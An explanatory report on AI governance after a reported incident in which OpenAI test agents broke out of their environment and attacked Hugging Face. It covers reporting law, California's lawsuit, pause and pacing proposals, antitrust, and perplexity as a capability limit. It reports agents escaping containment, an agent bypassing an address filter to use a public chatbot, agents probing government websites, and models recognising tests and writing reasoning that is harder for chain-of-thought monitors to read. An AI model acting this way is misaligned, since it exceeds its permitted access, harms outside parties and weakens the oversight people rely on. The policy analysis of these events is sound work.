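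The emergency office considered that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. A deputy director told state lawmakers on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", sixteen days before METR published the evidence of faked records. On that reading, SB 53 required none of the steps in the timeline, and OpenAI published its findings and gave METR access voluntarily. Hugging Face, the victim, had clearer obligations, because California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it.

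A broader definition alone would not have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so with a 15-day deadline its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. The law could have helped if it had also covered the warning signs. A report on what staff saw on 26 May would then have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack, but a report on the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

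Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring companies to report loss of control or model theft even when nobody has been harmed, and extending the rules to models used only internally. They would let companies send a short notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. Those details matter because existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. If only careful testing produces reportable findings, companies have a reason to test less carefully, so Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for the testing itself.

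In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's proposal is fairly narrow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it concerns conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, but a false tip submitted through a public form probably would not.

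### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large, such as storing explosives in a residential street.

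The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could break out of, ignored or missed signs that they had done so, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the cases. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices in question.

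OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

The strongest support for the state's case is OpenAI's own account of 27 June, when staff saw the agents' activity and let the test continue. This does not prove that the company knew the agents could attack outsiders. OpenAI's reply partly answers the charge of unusual recklessness, since other companies have had similar failures. It is a weaker answer to the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI promised about its own safeguards. The state filed its suit four months after the attack. Such a suit can change how a company prepares for the next incident, but it is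 no way to coordinate the response to one in progress.

### The coordination gap

In March 2026, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI governance puts most of its effort into preventing failures and too little into what happens afterwards. The paper examined the policies in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. These policies contain clear internal triggers, identify who decides, and commit the company to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they include little about how one company's response would fit with those of other companies, governments or the operators of essential services.

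Some scenarios also fall between the policies' categories. For example, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory but fail to improve itself, so that nobody could tell how serious the danger was. Or a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha warns that in such a crisis, the people who have to cooperate would either be talking for the first time or guessing how the others would decide.

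Companies have little incentive to close this gap alone. Everyone benefits from a well-prepared industry, but a company that pays for standby staff or slows its own work bears the burden itself. Vague plans also leave companies room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point lay, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

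Other fields have developed ways to coordinate before an emergency:

| Field | Existing arrangement | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for classifying incidents | Everyone understands quickly how serious an event is |
| Pandemic preparedness | The International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for reporting warning signs | Countries share information before they are certain |
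| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Lead agencies for each sector, with permanent channels to its companies | People know in advance whom to call |

Mengesha acknowledges that AI is harder to fit into such arrangements. Its harms fall into less distinct categories than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, and they may leave less time to respond. Nuclear and health officials also built trust over decades of practice.

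Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

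Such a comparison might have caught one problem in the July incident. Hugging Face first planned to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the companies behind those models had set them to refuse such material. Each arrangement made sense separately, and the conflict appeared only during the emergency. A registry would also have required OpenAI to write down who could stop a test, and how quickly, if agents reached the internet.

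Nobody has tried the registry, so the case for it rests on analogy. It would help most with emergencies that its panel had imagined, and few people would have imagined a thousand agents organising themselves through a service for installing software. A company could also file an impressive plan and then improvise in an emergency, so the bonds and drills may matter more than the documents. Mengesha responds that such a mechanism only has to improve on the present lack of coordination, not guarantee a good response.

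### Emergency exercises

Governments and companies have practised parts of such a response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with AI companies and other partners in 2024. The September exercise simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. About 150 specialists from US agencies, companies and foreign governments contributed to the resulting playbook, which the agency published in January 2025. It explains what information companies should share about an AI security incident and with whom, but sharing is voluntary.

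That playbook would have suited Hugging Face better than OpenAI. A victim that has found an intruder has an obvious reason to ask for help, but in June OpenAI's staff did not recognise that they had an emergency. AI companies could therefore usefully rehearse an ambiguous alert during a routine test, to see whether anyone stops the test. OpenAI says that it is centralising its incident response. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry a warning between them, but someone would first have to decide to send it.

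### A pause and a convention agreed in advance

An emergency plan could also cover the start of an intelligence explosion, when people might have to make many hard decisions within months. Under one proposal, the United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once capability reached an agreed threshold. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on problems that existing rules barely cover. The treaties might address limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

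A panel of leading experts would decide when the threshold had been reached, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from hostile acts such as stealing models. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations charter. Ideally, the threshold would come late enough for AI to help with the deliberations, but before any country became too powerful to bargain with.

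Like the trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a fixed threshold would give politicians an event to respond to instead of a trend. It would also give researchers a reason to draft treaties beforehand. A one-month pause is short enough for the leading country to risk. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has said that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, the United States could pause for a month and still be ahead.

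The threshold is a weak point because, with evidence as uncertain as METR's estimates for Anthropic, a panel might declare it reached too early or argue until it was too late. If progress were very fast, the convention might open after the most important changes had already happened. Agreeing to stop as soon as the panel decides would reduce that danger, but a false alarm would then mean a lost month of work and make the next alarm less credible.

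A month is also very little time to negotiate treaties, which usually take years. Supporters point out that much of a new country's constitution is often drafted before the constitutional convention meets. These treaties would also need years of drafting beforehand, or the promise of a convention would be worth little.

The country in the lead also has the least reason to stop, and might ignore the treaties once its advantage had grown. Supporters of a pause reply that it would make rivals less likely to steal the leading country's models, cut off its supplies or attack it first. Its own leaders might also fear losing their position in an unpredictable upheaval. Countries would have to make the promise while the outcome was still uncertain, as with a bargain to share the benefits of superintelligence.

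## The AI companies' plan to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement's web page lists 1,171 signatories, though Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

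The signatories warned that AI capability could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that the world might need a way to buy time. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they admitted the world does not have today. They wanted the government involved because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

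### Why each company keeps racing

Suppose two companies, A and B, are equally advanced, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below show how a company under commercial pressure might rank the outcomes, with higher scores being better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If company B slows, company A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore gains a point by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

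A penalty changes the result if it is larger than the gain from racing. A fine worth 2 points would make slowing the better choice in both columns. But a company will also consider its chance of escaping the fine. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, the expected fine would be half a point, and racing would still be the better choice.

Verification can work even without fines, because a company that sees its rival racing can start racing too. Suppose the scores are for each month of a year-long slowdown. Two companies that keep their word score 36 each. If A cheats from the start and B notices after two months and starts racing too, A scores 4 for two months and 2 for the other ten, a total of 28. If B takes seven months to notice, A scores 38, more than it would have scored by keeping its word. Checks therefore have to be quick as well as reliable. The temptation to cheat also returns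 near the end of a slowdown with a fixed end date, because a company that cheats then has little cooperation left to lose.

Shared fear of loss, by contrast, can make each company willing to slow down if it is sure that the other will. Suppose both companies believe that a race by either could end in disaster for both, and each counts that risk as a loss of 2 points. Racing against a company that has slowed down then scores 2, less than the 3 for slowing down too. But if the other company is racing, the danger exists either way, and joining the race (0) still beats holding back (−1). Verification would therefore be enough, without fines. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down roughly fits this case.

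But if each company that races adds 2 points of danger of its own, slowing down is the better choice even for a company whose rival keeps going. People who want a coordinated slowdown and people who want one company to stop alone disagree partly about which of these descriptions is right.

### Amodei's three steps

By September, company leaders were discussing a slowdown openly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to a Bloomberg report described in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

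The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support to be legal.
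3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei has not always wanted to slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models can do these things, which gives researchers something to study. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

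Amodei came to see the matter as urgent because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and because of the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack only partly supports his forecast. It showed that agents would cooperate against a target nobody had assigned, but not that they could keep control of millions of machines while defenders tried to remove them.

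Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most frontier models run, disagreed. Endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do, since every company in the table above, even one that intends to race, would like its rival to slow down.

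### Five principles for a law

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, turning from agreements to legislation. Its five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
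| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or stop internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside examiners with employee-like access |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match |

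Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from using AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on chips more efficient, which companies have done for years, to "full" self-improvement, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of full self-improvement and that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt it. A law against it needs a line somewhere between the two ends, but nobody has a precise test of how much human involvement is enough. A waiting period is easier to enforce because inspectors only need to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since.

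The initial wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During the wait, the company could not use its new model to make future frontier models more capable.

The wait limits how fast the feedback loop can run. Suppose better models cut the time to build a successor from six months to two months and then to two weeks. Without a limit, the cycle could keep getting shorter. With a 60-day wait, at most about six generations a year could each help build the next, and with a 90-day wait, about four. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

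These are upper limits on the number of cycles, not on progress. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so work on the next generation would continue, and one generation could be much better than the last. The agency would also need a firm definition of "significantly" greater capabilities, because a company could otherwise advance through a series of steps too small for the rule to cover.

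### What the companies have done

Anthropic announced several measures with the November essay. Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. During the 14-day wait, staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. The company also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security.

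Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay that long could erase a large part of any lead Anthropic has. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends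 to commercial pressure, including from investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier that month, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors did not immediately punish the company for slowing down, though one morning's trading is little evidence.

OpenAI has stopped work twice, both times after its agents broke out of their restrictions. The first time followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The second began on 20 September, when an agent was training on a search task. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to the company's report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then decided to pause "all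 other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can operate other software.

OpenAI made the wider pause public just after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Training resumed on 1 October, after a suspension of 11 days counted from the original incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause started on about 25 September, so it lasted roughly a week. OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of its frontier models,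 according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

These pauses show that a frontier company can stop its most important work at short notice and start again without obvious lasting damage. They are weaker evidence that companies could slow down together. OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own network, so it did not need to know what its rivals were doing. Anthropic chose its delay, but no other company had promised to match it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose shared safety standards and evolving limits on AI capability. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

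### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that trusted one another might break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

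Joint alignment research, common safety tests and exchanges of information about incidents would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to stop training for three months, or to release models no more than twice a year, looks much more like a limit on output. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the antitrust problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

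Good intentions may not make an agreement legal, even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to a pause would be making a similar argument, though about a much larger danger.

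An earlier Lawfare article proposed that Congress create safe harbours to protect defined kinds of safety cooperation from antitrust claims. It also proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say publicly that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Anthropic has also asked regulators for guidance. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry into the subject in February 2026. As of early December, neither appears to have issued new guidance or a waiver that covers an agreement to slow AI development.

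The inquiry may not help with a pause. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that the central question is whether cooperation harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Shared safety research could easily pass that test, but a pause would have more difficulty because its purpose is to delay some innovation. Agency guidance would also not stop private parties from suing for three times their losses.

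A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies could obey it without agreeing on anything with one another. This is a strong argument for the legislation Amodei now proposes. Until such a law exists, a company can safely slow down on its own, but in the table above that choice scores 1 if its rival races.

### Who should set the pace

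Some opponents think that rivals will overtake any American company that slows down. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop the country's progress because it was ahead of China. Amodei accepts this danger and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside the slowdown. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers did not slow down, waits of 60 to 90 days could use up such a lead within two to six generations of models. A domestic law can therefore provide some time, but an agreement with China would still be needed.

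Others suspect that safety rules would mainly help the companies that propose them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge and argues that more regulation could entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

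Amodei's principles partly address this charge, because they exempt companies that are well behind the frontier and would make the leader wait whenever it trained a significantly better model. But a challenger that caught up would have to meet the same requirements with less money and fewer staff. Even if the charge is true, the danger may be real, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. Congress could reduce the larger companies' advantage by paying for the tests and letting an independent agency set the thresholds.

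In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after Amodei's first essay, Dave Karpf objects to the companies' role for a different reason. He doubts that the industry should police itself and thinks Amodei already has too much power, whether or not Amodei's concern is sincere. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

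Amodei's second essay goes some way towards this position by proposing that government or licensed testers be able to block a model. Anthropic's current measures do not, because the company chose the length of the wait, decides which models "advance the frontier" and can end the experiment when it likes. Before a law passes, company action can still show legislators which measures work and what they cost. It may also be faster, since Congress might have taken much longer than OpenAI did in September to order a pause, or might never have ordered one.

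Amodei also argues that a careful company can influence the others, which the essays call a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

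Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is a poor bargain. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so raising other companies to it would still leave them unsafe. This objection is hard to answer with Amodei's evidence, which concerns whether other companies copy Anthropic's practices, not whether those practices would control a much more capable model. Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's admission that the influence works to some extent from second place. If so, a company could set an example without leading the race. Mowshowitz nevertheless supports much of the proposed law, including its protection for state rules and for the right to sue.

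### The case for stopping

The statistician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits.

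On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. At least the upper end of that range falls within the extra year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's voluntary wait falls far short of that, so by his reasoning it is useful mainly as a trial of the legal one.

Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger, a position its supporters call SURA. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do. Scott Alexander has argued against the position, and Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's arguments. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay the technology's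 benefits, and believes that companies can build AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The disagreement is about how much a single company can change. If Anthropic stopped alone, the world might become slightly more dangerous, because other companies might reach the same capabilities a few months later with weaker safeguards. Stopping could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's own models add substantially to the danger, or if it would persuade governments to act. Nobody has tried it, so both sides are guessing how rivals and politicians would respond.

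In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new data centres for AI. Officials could easily check compliance, because a large building site is much harder to hide than a training run. But companies would still have their existing computing power and could keep finding better algorithms, so the moratorium would probably slow AI self-improvement much less than a ban on training would.

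Other opponents have gone to court to block further development of the most advanced models. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order would apply to all five companies at once, so none would have to trust the others or risk an antitrust suit by agreeing to stop. But it would not bind developers in other countries. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge that developing these models is an unfair business practice, and that a court should stop an industry that Congress has allowed to continue. Even if the suit fails, it could lead executives to say less about the risks, because their public warnings can become evidence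 against them.

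## Perplexity as a shared limit on model capability

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed. Under the law Amodei has proposed, for example, a company would have to wait after training a significantly more capable model, so someone must be able to tell how much more capable the new model is. If every company measured this differently, each could sincerely believe it was keeping the agreement and its rivals were not.

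In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a limit on model capability that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A good measure for such a limit would give equally capable models the same score, whichever company built them. It would also need to be hard to manipulate, because a company close to the limit would gain by making its model look weaker than it is. Finally, it would need to track the abilities that make a model dangerous, or the limit could stop a harmless model and allow a dangerous one.

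### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. The average is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

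loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose two models have read the words "We ate" and must predict the rest of the sentence "We ate fish and chips". With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation looks like this:

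| Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln p | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| and | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| chips | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Average (loss) | | 0.84 | | 0.51 |

Model A has a perplexity of 2.3, which means its predictions were typically as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely words. Model B has a perplexity of 1.7.

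A model can predict "chips" after "fish and" with only some familiarity with English, but predicting the next line of a long computer program takes some grasp of what the program is for. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore treats prediction as the main source of a model's intelligence and most other training methods as ways of harnessing it. On this view, a single number, perplexity, can summarise a wide range of abilities. A limit on perplexity would also account for gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would not.

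### OpenAI's scores and the proposed limit

Pachocki released OpenAI's scores with the proposal on 22 November, although the scores give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 when models began producing major mathematical results. An unreleased model from November scored 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

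Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so a model would typically be as uncertain about the next token as a person is about a coin toss. Pachocki extrapolated this value from recent progress, and nothing in the mathematics makes it a turning point. Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

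*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), reports scores for 13 models. OpenAI tested them all on the same material from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the recent rate continued from the November model's score, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, in early February 2027, and 0.68 in about four months, in late March. That leaves companies very little time to agree on a first limit below 0.70.

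Part of the acceleration could come from testing on code. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on code in particular. This is less worrying because Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight models' perplexity scores on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection rose and fell together. OpenAI also admits that it had little suitable code to test on.

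Under the proposed rule, developers would agree on a limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor is a program, often another AI model, that checks this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move on to the next limit. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to evaluate such powerful models and how to attack one another's arguments that a model is safe.

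OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse in the 0.68–0.70 range, and expects models to recognise tests more often. This link with monitoring is a stronger case for using perplexity than its link with particular dangerous abilities, a link people have noticed only afterwards. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

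### Altman and Brockman's essay

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Their essay's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

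Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that did not. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki had not named a first limit or a starting date either.

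The Canadian writer Stephen Downes described the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only after a difficult safety test could hold a company back for years. But it is a fair description of the present position, since OpenAI could train a model with a loss of 0.67 tomorrow without breaking any promise it has made. Several OpenAI employees said in response to early criticism that they were not yet making a specific proposal.

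### Scores that cannot be compared

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, or to explain why it thought perplexity was a poor measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did both on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure, published the loss of Anthropic's models back to 2023, and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit.

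A shared limit would be difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI each score their models on their own code and in their own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, has 0.761 on OpenAI's. If these figures were directly comparable, Anthropic would have passed Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window before he proposed it, with a model that hardly anyone would now use. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

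Differences in how companies divide text into tokens account for some of the gap. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. In the example above, model A gave the three words "fish and chips" a combined probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.08. Its average loss over the three tokens is 0.84. If another company's model gave the words the same combined probability but divided them into six tokens, its average loss would be 0.42, and it would seem twice as good despite predicting the text equally well.

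This part of the problem is easy to solve, as OpenAI's employees said. A scorer can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. The difference in test material is a bigger obstacle, because some code is easier to predict, and neither company is likely to give a rival its private software to test on.

### Gains that the score misses

Kaplan's most important objection is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. That later stage can make a model far more capable without changing the loss of the pretrained model underneath. To show this, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures:

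| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its rough minimum capability, but not how capable later training could make it.

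OpenAI's scores show the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training done after pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of that progress.

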